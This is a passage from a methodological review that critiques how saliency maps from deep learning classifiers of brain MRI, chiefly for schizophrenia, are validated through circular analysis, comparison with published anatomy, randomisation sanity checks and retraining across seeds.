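The third criterion for choosing networks was that their maps differ between patients and controls. The next step was to test the chosen networks' maps for such differences, apparently on the same scans. Statisticians call this circular analysis or double dipping, which Makin and Orban de Xivry describe as using the same data first to define what to test and then to test it.

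Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how misleading this can be in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Following a common procedure for functional brain scans, they used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to different conditions, then trained a simple classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier appeared to identify which task a person was doing from brain activity with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels with independent data, accuracy fell to chance both for the random numbers and for the task in the real scans. They found at least one such error in 42% of 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008.

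The differences between the patient and control maps are almost certainly not noise. Picking the best of seven networks can make a chance result several times more likely, but that is nowhere near enough to produce p-values of two in a million or two in a trillion. However, the fact that both chosen networks show a group difference doesn't count as a finding, because they would not have been chosen without one. The selection affects the location of the difference less, since none of the three criteria favoured frontal regions.

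Excluding the misclassified scans is a more serious form of selection. If someone assigned the diagnoses by tossing a coin, a network trained on them would learn nothing useful, but it would still be right about roughly half of the 38 or 39 held-out scans. Among those scans, all the "patients" would have high scores and all the "controls" low ones. Selvaraju and colleagues show that in one type of network, which averages each final feature map and combines the averages with a single set of weights, the average of *R* over all cells equals the score. In such a network, the remaining coin-toss patients would always have a higher average *R* than the remaining coin-toss controls. ResNet18 and BrainID end with two dense layers, which makes the relationship looser, but a map built from the slopes and features behind a score will usually still follow that score to some extent.

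If BrainID's distances follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the table, the distance *d* alone would separate patients from controls with an AUC of about 0.99. The networks' own average AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.85, although the best folds will have been better. A map computed from a network should not reveal the diagnosis more reliably than the network does. Here it can, because the diagnosis helped determine which scans were kept and may also have determined which formula was used. The control analysis with both formulas should therefore include the misclassified scans.

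Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend independent data for the final test. Jelitzki and colleagues have such data, because they used only one of the five folds for each architecture. The other four contain about 150 scans, and for each scan there is a network that was not trained on it. They could select the architectures on one fold and test for group differences on the rest. This would also show whether the right frontal regions appear for all five versions of BrainID and ResNet18 or only for the best one. For single maps, *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) presents a test that treats a highlighted region as a hypothesis selected by the network and adjusts the p-value for that selection.

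### The case for the approach

Jelitzki and colleagues make a reasonable case for looking beyond accuracy. Their seven networks were about equally accurate but had very different maps, so choosing between them by accuracy would have taught someone nothing about how they work. Their procedure for comparing many people's maps doesn't need a list of affected regions in advance and could be applied to other psychiatric disorders. They regard the agreement with earlier imaging studies as support for the procedure.

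The researchers acknowledge that the maps lack precision and regional focus, that Grad-CAM's smoothing may have distorted the assignment to atlas regions, and that the centre of mass does not show where a network's attention is high. They suspect that the small sample limited how well the networks generalise, and they caution that good performance does not guarantee that a model has captured a genuine relationship.

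Their hope that maps can expose a bad network has a precedent. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced set of images rose from 82% to 90%, confirming the gender bias they had suspected from the maps.

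The schizophrenia study has no equivalent of that last step. Jelitzki and colleagues suggest that implausible maps might indicate memorisation of the dataset. But memorising the training scans would not help a network classify held-out scans, and the four networks whose maps had the most intensity outside the brain did about as well on those as the others. They may still have learned something peculiar to the MCIC collection, which supplied both the training and held-out scans. In that case, they should lose more accuracy than BrainID and ResNet18 on schizophrenia scans from another source. If all seven networks lost about the same, mass accuracy would be a poor guide to which of them to trust.

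Jelitzki and colleagues propose that future work add measures of this kind to the training objective, so that a network learns to produce maps focused on the brain. This might lead to better networks, but high mass accuracy could no longer serve as a check on the training, because it would be a result of that training.

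## Comparing saliency maps with published brain anatomy

Schizophrenia researchers usually defend a saliency map by pointing out that it highlights regions that earlier studies have linked to the illness. Jelitzki and colleagues, for example, counted agreement with earlier imaging studies in favour of their procedure. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The map gives a certain region high values.
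2. Earlier studies found that this region differs between patients and controls.
3. A map would be unlikely to pick out such a region unless it showed what the network uses.
4. Therefore, the network detects the effect of schizophrenia in that region.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is true only if the regions linked to schizophrenia make up a small part of the brain. The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because the network might be responding to something else in that region, such as blur from head movement.

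### Three papers and the regions they name

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging structural MRI with cognitive function for individual level classification*, trained a network on scans of 38 people with early psychosis and 39 controls. They averaged the Grad-CAM maps of everyone in the dataset and found high values in the frontal and temporal lobes and in grey matter deep in the brain (the putamen, the head of the caudate nucleus and the thalamus). They called these regions "highly consistent" with earlier studies.

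In *An Interpretable Cross-Attentive Multi-modal MRI Fusion Framework for Schizophrenia Diagnosis*, Zhou, Orlichenko and colleagues (2024) combined structural and functional scans. They used Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each feature map by how much the output changes when that feature map masks the input. The structural maps started as grids of 5 × 7 × 5 cells, so each cell stood for about 12,000 voxels. They enlarged the maps, averaged them over all participants and ranked the regions of the AAL atlas, with the cingulum, thalamus and caudate ranking highest. They presented the agreement with previous studies as further validation of their framework.

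In *MultiViT2*, Bi, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, a network that divides its input into patches and learns how much weight each patch should give the others. They averaged these weights, called attention weights, over all layers to make a map, and described the highlighted regions as consistent with the established literature.

| Study | Participants | Type of map | Regions named |
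|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 77 | Grad-CAM | frontal and temporal lobes, putamen, head of caudate, thalamus |
| Zhou and colleagues | 620 | Score-CAM | cingulum, thalamus, caudate |
| Bi and colleagues | 1,642 | attention weights | cerebellum, caudate, precuneus, superior frontal orbital gyrus |
| Jelitzki and colleagues | 192 | Grad-CAM | right superior frontal gyrus, triangular part of right inferior frontal gyrus |

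The first three lists have only the caudate in common, and the fourth doesn't include it. Zhou and colleagues and Bi and colleagues even took some of their scans from the same three American collections. The studies used different networks and attribution methods, so their lists could differ without any being wrong. But all four research groups found earlier work that agreed with their list, which suggests agreement is easy to find.

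One of the matches seems to be based only on a shared name. Zhou and colleagues support their finding in the cingulum by citing studies of the cingulum bundle, a white matter tract. In the AAL atlas, however, "cingulum" refers to the cingulate cortex, which is grey matter, and they had processed their structural scans into grey matter maps. They could have supported the correct region just as easily, because plenty of research covers the cingulate cortex in schizophrenia.

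### How much of the brain differs in schizophrenia

The best evidence on cortical anatomy comes from ENIGMA, a consortium whose members analyse their own scans with the same software and then pool the results. *Cortical Brain Abnormalities in 4474 Individuals With Schizophrenia and 5098 Control Subjects* (Van Erp, Walton and colleagues, 2018) combined data from 39 centres. It divided the cortex into 68 regions, 34 on each side, and compared patients with controls after adjusting for age and sex.

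The patients' cortex was significantly thinner in 66 of the 68 regions. The exceptions were the left and right pericalcarine cortex, at the back of the brain, where visual signals first arrive. The surface area of the cortex was also smaller in 66 regions, all except a narrow part of the cingulate cortex on each side.

Van Erp and colleagues express each difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

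$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{patients}} - \bar{x}_{\text{controls}}}{s}$$

For thickness, *d* ranged from −0.54 in the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, to −0.08 in the left pericalcarine cortex. The effects on surface area were smaller, and the largest was −0.25. The review *Neuroimaging in schizophrenia* lists the other large differences in thickness. These were between −0.38 and −0.45 in the superior, middle and inferior temporal gyri, −0.43 in the left superior frontal gyrus, −0.42 in part of the right inferior frontal gyrus and −0.41 in the insula on both sides.

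These differences are small. The largest percentage difference was 3.3%, in the left parahippocampal gyrus. If the cortex is 3 mm thick, that is 0.1 mm, or a twentieth of the width of a voxel in the scans that Jelitzki and colleagues used.

An earlier ENIGMA study compared the deeper brain structures of 2,028 patients and 2,540 controls. According to *ENIGMA and global neuroscience*, a review of the consortium's work, the patients had a smaller hippocampus (*d* = −0.46), amygdala (−0.31), thalamus (−0.31) and nucleus accumbens (−0.25), and larger lateral ventricles (0.37) and pallidum (0.21). That list does not include the caudate, the only structure that the first three studies in the table share.

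The averages replicate well. *Subtyping psychotic disorders using a data-driven approach* reports effects of 0.20 to 0.40 in a separate group of people with psychosis, and the pattern across brain measures correlated with ENIGMA's at 0.80. So the second premise of the argument is usually true, but it's true of nearly every region of the cortex, which weakens the argument.

Van Erp and colleagues found that the fusiform gyrus was thinner in patients both before and after adjusting for each person's average cortical thickness. The precuneus was thinner before the adjustment but thicker after it, so a researcher whose map highlights the precuneus could cite the same study for thinning or, relative to the rest of the cortex, for thickening.

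### What a difference of half a standard deviation means

Suppose a measure follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread, and the averages are 0.5 standard deviations apart. The share of the two curves that overlaps, and the accuracy of the best rule based on this measure alone, are

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{2}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{2}\right)$$

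where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For *d* = 0.5, the overlap is 80% and the accuracy is 60%, assuming equal numbers of patients and controls. The rule puts the cut-off halfway between the averages. Among 100 patients and 100 controls, it would get about 120 people right, compared with 100 for tossing a coin.

| Measure | Size of *d* | Overlap | Accuracy | AUC |
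|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right fusiform thickness | 0.54 | 79% | 61% | 0.65 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.46 | 82% | 59% | 0.63 |
| Lateral ventricle volume | 0.37 | 85% | 57% | 0.60 |
| Thalamus volume | 0.31 | 88% | 56% | 0.59 |
| Left pericalcarine thickness | 0.08 | 97% | 52% | 0.52 |

The seven networks in the 192-brain study had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, so none can have relied on a single measure like these. Six measures with *d* = 0.5 would together give an AUC of about 0.81 if they were independent. But regions tend to be thick or thin together in the same person, so a network would probably need more than six measures, or some other kind of information. A faithful map of a network that used ordinary anatomical differences should therefore be spread over many regions. Finding the top three regions in the literature checks only a small part of what such a network uses.

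### How often a random map would match

Imagine choosing three of ENIGMA's 68 cortical regions at random, without looking at a scan. The chance that all three are among the 66 with thinner cortex is

$$\frac{66}{68}\times\frac{65}{67}\times\frac{64}{66} \approx 0.91$$

The strength of a match as evidence depends on how much more often a faithful map would produce it than an uninformative one:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{faithful map})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{uninformative map})}$$

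If a faithful map always matched, this ratio would be 1/0.91, or about 1.1. A match should then raise someone's confidence that a map is faithful from 50% to 52%. The frontal regions in the 192-brain study are similarly weak evidence, since nearly any pair of cortical regions would have agreed with ENIGMA.

A shorter list makes a match more informative. Van Erp and colleagues single out 12 regions with the largest differences in thickness. Three regions chosen at random would all be on that list only 0.4% of the time. A faithful map might often miss too, because a network can classify scans without using every affected region. But if it matched even 20% of the time, a match would be about 45 times as likely with a faithful map as with random choices.

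That figure is too generous for a real saliency map. Ten of the 12 regions are in the temporal lobes and insula, five close together on each side. Grad-CAM produces large, smooth patches, and one patch that fell on a temporal lobe by chance could cover several of these regions. A fair comparison therefore needs random maps with patches of the same size. Researchers can make these by shifting or rotating the real map within the brain thousands of times, then count how often the displaced maps match the list at least as well as the original.

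But displaced maps don't reproduce the biases of the attribution method, such as a tendency to highlight the centre of the image or strong edges. To control for these, one could train the same kind of network on the same scans with shuffled diagnoses, then compute its maps in the same way. Maps from a network trained to predict sex would also be a useful comparison. If they match ENIGMA's schizophrenia findings as well as the schizophrenia classifier's maps do, the match is little evidence that the classifier uses anything specific to schizophrenia.

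Networks with shuffled diagnoses are especially important when researchers subtract the controls' average map from the patients'. With input times gradient and a linear model, the average saliency of voxel *v* differs between the groups by

$$\bar{I}_v^{\,\text{patients}} - \bar{I}_v^{\,\text{controls}} = w_v\left(\bar{x}_v^{\,\text{patients}} - \bar{x}_v^{\,\text{controls}}\right)$$

where $w_v$ is the model's weight for that voxel. Suppose the weights are random numbers. The subtraction still gives zero wherever the groups have the same average brightness, and tends to give large values where their anatomy differs most. The result would resemble published anatomy even though the model had learned nothing. Displaced maps would not expose this problem, because the match in location is real. It just comes from the scans and not from the network.

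Replacing the yes-or-no list with the full set of effect sizes would also help. A researcher could calculate the average saliency of each of the 68 regions and correlate these averages with ENIGMA's values of *d*, as the psychosis study did with its own anatomical measurements. This would also test whether saliency is low where the anatomical differences are small, which can't be tested by looking only at the top regions.

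None of the three papers describes a comparison with random maps. Without one, the matches they report with published anatomy provide almost no evidence that the saliency maps show what the networks use. The matches are also weak evidence that the networks detect schizophrenia. Accuracy on new people is much better evidence of that.

### Agreement and faithfulness in functional MRI

The base-rate objection implies that agreement with the literature is weak evidence that a map shows what the classifier uses. An experiment on functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, suggests that choosing an attribution method by this agreement can be misleading. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) compared nine attribution methods on networks trained to predict what a person was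 doing or feeling from a map of brain activity.

Thomas and colleagues trained ten copies of a 3D convolutional network on each of three datasets. In the first, 44 people moved their fingers, toes or tongue. In the second, 44 people looked at faces, places, tools or body parts during a memory task. In the third, 58 people felt heat on the arm or looked at photographs, including pictures of a former partner (the rejection condition). Average accuracy on new people was 96% for movements, 78% for images and 89% for heat versus rejection, all well above chance.

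They then scored the attribution methods in three ways. To test agreement, they measured how closely the saliency maps resembled two kinds of standard brain map. One came from a conventional analysis of the same scans, which tests each voxel separately. The other came from NeuroQuery, software that uses 13,459 published imaging studies to predict where activity should appear. To test faithfulness, they set a growing share of the highest-scoring voxels to zero and recorded how soon the network's accuracy fell to chance. Finally, they checked whether the saliency maps changed when the network had random weights or had been trained on shuffled labels.

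Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result of guided backpropagation by an enlarged Grad-CAM map. DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences backwards. DeepLift SHAP averages the DeepLift results over many reference scans.

| Method | Agrees with standard brain maps | Faithful | Changes with labels and weights |
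|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | yes | no | yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | yes | no | yes |
| Gradient | yes | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes | no | no |
| DeepLift SHAP | no | yes | yes |
| DeepLift | no | yes | no |
| Integrated gradients | no | yes | no |
| LRP | no | yes | no |
| Input times gradient | no | yes | no |

Each "yes" means only that a method did well compared with the others. The agreement and faithfulness columns are exact opposites. The last column matches neither, because DeepLift SHAP did well along with three of the four methods that agreed with the standard maps, while SmoothGrad did poorly.

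Thomas and colleagues attribute the opposition to redundancy. Neighbouring voxels tend to be active together, so a network needs only a few of them, and a faithful map marks only those few. The conventional analysis marks every voxel whose activity is associated with the state. A sensitivity map is closer to this result because it marks more of the voxels that could change the output. In the scans of people looking at faces, most methods marked the area known to respond to faces. The gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation also marked several other regions found by the conventional analysis, but LRP and integrated gradients did not.

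This explanation is plausible, but the faithfulness test may have exaggerated the gap. Thomas and colleagues ignored the sign of the gradient, so the voxels they removed first could have included evidence against the right answer. For example, a toy model with the score *S* = 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ + 2 gives a score of 1 when both inputs are 1. The unsigned gradient ranks *x*₂ first, but setting *x*₂ to zero raises the score to 5. Input times gradient keeps the sign and ranks *x*₁ first, and setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the score to −2. The test also removes voxels by setting them to zero, which suits methods that measure contributions relative to zero. The sign problem applies to the gradient and SmoothGrad but doesn't obviously explain the poor results of the two guided methods.

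Several of the nine methods are closely related, so their results are not independent evidence. The methods may not split in exactly the same way on structural scans, but the redundancy that Thomas and colleagues describe is also present in schizophrenia, where most of the cortex is slightly thinner. These results suggest that a researcher who tried all nine methods and published the map that best fitted the literature would tend to choose one of the less faithful ones.

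Thomas and colleagues are more permissive. They recommend DeepLift SHAP for understanding a network's decisions, but guided backpropagation for studying how the brain represents mental states, because its maps agree best with other evidence. The second recommendation is hard to accept when the goal is to find new regions. If researchers trust a method because it reproduces the conventional analysis, they could run the conventional analysis instead. Where the two disagree, their agreement elsewhere is weak evidence that the saliency map is right. Thomas and colleagues do advise comparing every explanation with standard analyses, and they suggest that simpler models would be enough for many studies of this kind.

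### Why Alzheimer's disease is an easier test

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for structural MRI in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*. They measured how much saliency maps from a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease overlapped with a brain map from a large meta-analysis of earlier studies. They made the saliency maps with LRP, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM.

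The test makes more sense for Alzheimer's disease than for schizophrenia. Alzheimer's destroys much more tissue, and in its earlier stages the loss is concentrated in and around the hippocampus. A random map would seldom highlight that area, so a match is stronger evidence. The signal is also strong. If hippocampal volume differed by two standard deviations, for example, that volume alone would classify 84% of people correctly, so an accurate network would be likely to use it. In schizophrenia, with *d* = 0.5 and dozens of similarly affected regions, a good network doesn't have to use any particular one.

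Munroe and colleagues describe earlier Alzheimer's studies in which maps made with LRP and guided backpropagation all identified the hippocampi and other temporal lobe structures. The studies used scans from the same large public collection, so their findings are not fully independent, but the schizophrenia papers in the table show no comparable agreement.

Even here, a faithful map could score lower on overlap, because a network might detect a shrunken hippocampus from the enlarged ventricle next to it. Good overlap also wouldn't guarantee that a method works for schizophrenia, since a method that finds one strong, compact signal might fail on a weak signal spread over most of the cortex.

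### A groove whose location anatomists know

Mamalakis, Al-Manea and colleagues (2023), in *An explainable three dimensional framework to uncover learning patterns*, chose a task related to psychosis in which the target has a definite location in the brain. The target is the paracingulate sulcus, a groove on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that runs parallel to the cingulate sulcus. Not everyone has it, and researchers have linked its shape to hallucinations in schizophrenia. Two experts recorded whether it was present in the scans of 596 people: 183 with a diagnosis on the schizophrenia spectrum, 151 with one on the bipolar spectrum and 262 controls.

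The networks had to reproduce these labels from one hemisphere at a time, shown either as an image of the boundary between grey and white matter or as a "skeleton" that traces the grooves. They labelled about 73% of left hemispheres correctly and 56–58% of right hemispheres. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 60 people, so the result for the right hemisphere is hard to distinguish from guessing. A saliency map for that side may therefore come from a network that had learned almost nothing about the groove.

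Mamalakis and colleagues computed Grad-CAM and SHAP maps and combined each kind into a summary for the whole group. They then mixed the two summaries with a third image, called Shape, which shows where the brains vary most from person to person. For the skeleton images, they counted the highest-scoring voxels in each groove of an atlas. The maps concentrated on the superior temporal sulcus, on the side of the brain, with smaller contributions from grooves in the parietal lobe. They had no specific focus on the part of the atlas that contains the paracingulate sulcus.

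Some of the separate Grad-CAM and SHAP summaries did give a little weight to the correct area, and the maps for the boundary images often included the frontal lobe and the neighbouring cingulate gyrus. But those are large regions, and the maps also covered much of the rest of the brain.

Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the other regions as a sign of shared development. The superior temporal sulcus starts to appear at about 26 weeks of gestation and the group of grooves that includes the paracingulate sulcus at about 31 weeks, so they suggest that events in this period influence both. They also note that the highlighted regions resemble those whose activity is most closely connected with the paracingulate area. Their interpretation could be right, since a network can predict one groove from another if the two vary together.

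Another possible explanation is that grooves that vary a lot between people could stand out in the final map whether or not the network used them. In the mixture that scored best on the skeleton images, the weights were 0.85 for Shape, 0.5 for SHAP and 0.1 for Grad-CAM, so 59% of the total went to Shape, which is computed without the network. Mamalakis and colleagues report higher faithfulness for the mixture (correlations of 0.19 to 0.27) than for SHAP (0.07 to 0.20) or Grad-CAM (0.04 to 0.16). But for this test they used the Shape image as the network's input, which probably favours a map made largely from Shape.

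This case also shows that a comparison with anatomy can rule out little. Maps centred on the paracingulate sulcus would have counted as confirmation, but when they centred elsewhere, the result became a hypothesis about brain development. Two more networks could help distinguish the explanations, one trained only on the inner frontal area around the sulcus and the other on the hemisphere with that area blanked out. If the second network still got about 73% right on the left side, the rest of the hemisphere would contain enough information to predict the sulcus. If it fell to chance while the first did well, the information would lie in the area that the maps mostly did not highlight.

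## Randomising and retraining the network

A randomisation test can check a saliency map without knowledge of what schizophrenia does to the brain, which a comparison with published anatomy requires. A researcher computes the map for a scan, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. The weights hold everything the network learned about the diagnosis, so a map that looks the same with random weights can't show what the network learned.

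### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They gave the last layer random weights and recomputed the map, then randomised the layer before it as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, their network for photographs. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

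After each step they measured how similar the new map was to the original. One measure was rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the values. Another measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

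The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset because their maps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. Input times gradient and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after several steps of randomisation, but the rank correlation between the original and new maps, calculated with the signs of the values kept, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

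A linear model with three voxels shows how both can happen. Suppose the voxels have brightness 0, 1 and 10 and the trained weights are 1, −2 and 1. Input times gradient gives the map 0, −2, 10. With random weights of −1.5, 1 and −0.8, the map becomes 0, 1, −8. Without the signs, the voxels are in the same order in both maps and the rank correlation is 1, because the unsigned map mostly reproduces the brightness of the image. With the signs, the order reverses and the correlation is −1. Over many sets of random weights centred on zero, the signed correlation would average 0.

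Input times gradient can reach 100% on the mass accuracy criterion of Jelitzki and colleagues even if the network's weights are random. If a scan's background has the value 0, the map is 0 everywhere outside the brain, so all of its intensity falls inside a whole-brain mask.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the choice of measure. On the photographs, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because coarse, smooth maps have little fine detail in which to differ.

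Adebayo and colleagues also explain why a network with random weights can produce a convincing map. They analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter and a ReLU, then adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area these are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value, but at an edge only some are on, and the value changes. The map therefore traces edges, whatever the filter's weights are. They also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

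The borders of the ventricles are among the sharpest edges in a brain scan, so a saliency method that only traced edges could seem to have detected the enlarged ventricles associated with schizophrenia.

### Training on shuffled labels

In the second test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared the saliency maps it produced with those that a network trained on the true labels produced for the same images.

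The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into less connected patches. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of each digit. The input times gradient and integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the memorising network's maps for legitimate ones.

For schizophrenia research, retraining the network on shuffled diagnoses is a closer control than randomising its weights, because a classifier trained on about 150 brains could partly memorise them. Its maps would then show the features it uses to recognise individuals.

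### Why noise passes and faithful maps may not

Later work showed that the results depend on the task as well as the method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used ordinary images, many of them with one main object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used custom images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on these images. In the functional MRI experiment by Thomas and colleagues, guided backpropagation also changed with the weights and labels. So a method that fails on one network and dataset may still be sensitive to the weights of another network.

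Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and recorded how far the network's score fell, these methods clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients. (Guided backpropagation did poorly on a similar measure in the functional MRI experiment, so this ranking may not hold for brain scans.)

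One of their two explanations is noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the SSIM, the best possible result on this test. Now take a method that draws the same edges whatever the weights are. Set the variance of the edges to 1 and ignore *C*. The factor is 2/(1 + 1) = 1, a clear failure. If the method adds independent noise of variance 9 to each map, the factor falls to 2/(10 + 10) = 0.1. The method now seems to pass although it still contains no information about the network. Gradient maps are noisy, so the test favours them.

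The other explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to part of an image, that part can't affect the output through the random layers above, and a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has them, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The network had changed so little that even a faithful map should have looked much the same.

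Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved a theorem about two groups of units that feed the same unit through random weights. Suppose the groups are the same size and every unit in one is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. By their formula, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

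These objections are relevant to the networks of Jelitzki and colleagues. ResNet18 has skip connections, and in all five pretrained networks only two dense layers at the end were trained on schizophrenia scans. Randomising those two layers would change Grad-CAM's weights, but not the feature maps it combines. Suppose two feature maps of four cells are (0, 1, 8, 0) and (0, 2, 6, 1). If Grad-CAM gives each a weight of 0.5 in the trained network, the saliency map is (0, 1.5, 7, 0.5). With random final layers, the weights might be 1.2 and −0.3, which gives (0, 0.6, 7.8, 0). The third cell has by far the highest value in both saliency maps because the pretrained filters respond strongly there. If the right frontal clusters persisted with random final layers, they would depend little on what the networks learned about schizophrenia.

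### Attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the randomisation test. One randomises the network from the input upwards and reduces noise before comparing the maps, by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. Gradient-based methods did worse with the averaging than without it, as the noise objection predicts, while LRP and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise that this averaging can remove accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

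The other version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low if most values fall into one bin and high if they spread evenly over many. The score is the relative increase in entropy after the whole network has random weights:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map of the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of values in bin *i*. A faithful method should give a random network a more disordered map, so *q* should be positive.

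This removes the advantage that noisy maps have over smooth ones in pixel comparisons, but it also discards location. Suppose a four-voxel map changes from (5, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 5) when the weights become random. Both maps contain the same values, so *q* = 0 even though the highlighted voxel has moved. This is a serious drawback in brain imaging, where people usually want to know the location.

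The entropy version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. No method did best on every network. A map of random numbers, which should always have come last, sometimes ranked slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test and its two repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and the repaired versions usually scored higher.

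| Method | Verdict in 2018 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | noise improves its score |
| Grad-CAM | pass | ranked slightly below random maps in some settings |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | passes on other tasks |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | passes if the comparison keeps the signs |

Neither group of critics disputes the basic idea of the test, that a map should depend on the network's weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested meets that standard.

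A method can pass this test and still highlight the wrong part of the brain. For example, one that computed the gradient correctly and then swapped left and right would produce maps that change with the weights exactly as much as the gradient's do, so it would pass whenever the gradient passes. But if a network used only the left temporal lobe, this method would highlight the right one.

### Ten networks trained on the same scans

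Retraining is a different test, in which the maps should ideally stay the same. A researcher trains the network several times on the same data, each time with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the scans. Every copy has learned something, so large differences between their maps weaken any conclusions about the brain drawn from a single network.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, ran this experiment on structural MRI. They used scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 healthy people from OASIS-3, a public collection. Their network had five convolutional blocks, each followed by pooling, and one final layer. They trained it from ten random seeds and applied six attribution methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, input times gradient, gradient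 SHAP and deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation.

For the same person and attribution method, some networks' maps gave an area positive values while others gave it negative ones. To measure the disagreement, Shi and colleagues replaced each map's values with their ranks and calculated an intraclass correlation, treating the ten networks as raters of the same voxels. This correlation is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if they don't agree at all. All six methods scored below 0.5. The researchers concluded that people should be very careful about using saliency maps as biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease).

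That advice is sensible, but the experiment can't show that the attribution methods were at fault. The networks' overall accuracy was 75%, and they did much worse on patients than on healthy people. Healthy people made up 75.5% of the dataset, so a program that labelled everyone healthy would have been about as accurate. If the networks had learned little about schizophrenia, there is no reason to expect their saliency maps to highlight the same regions, even if the attribution methods worked correctly.

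Shi and colleagues also recognised that each map might correctly show what its network learned, but that different networks might have learned different things. They used ranks to reduce this problem. Ranks remove differences in scale, so a map with values from 0 to 100 can match one with values from 0 to 1. But ranks don't help if the networks use different regions.

Their earlier paper, *Understanding the role of saliency maps for biomarker research* (2023), added synthetic 3D images for which they knew the correct answer. Every attribution method they tried failed at least one of the paper's measurements.

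### How two faithful maps can disagree

The case of two regions that carry the same information can be worked out exactly. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be measurements of regions A and B, and suppose they are equal in every person. A linear network computes

$$S = w_A x_A + w_B x_B$$

and training aims for a score equal to the shared measurement. Any weights that add up to 1 achieve this perfectly. The network could use only A, with weights (1, 0), or only B, with (0, 1). It could also use (3, −2), in which case the map would mark B as evidence against the illness even though B says the same thing as A.

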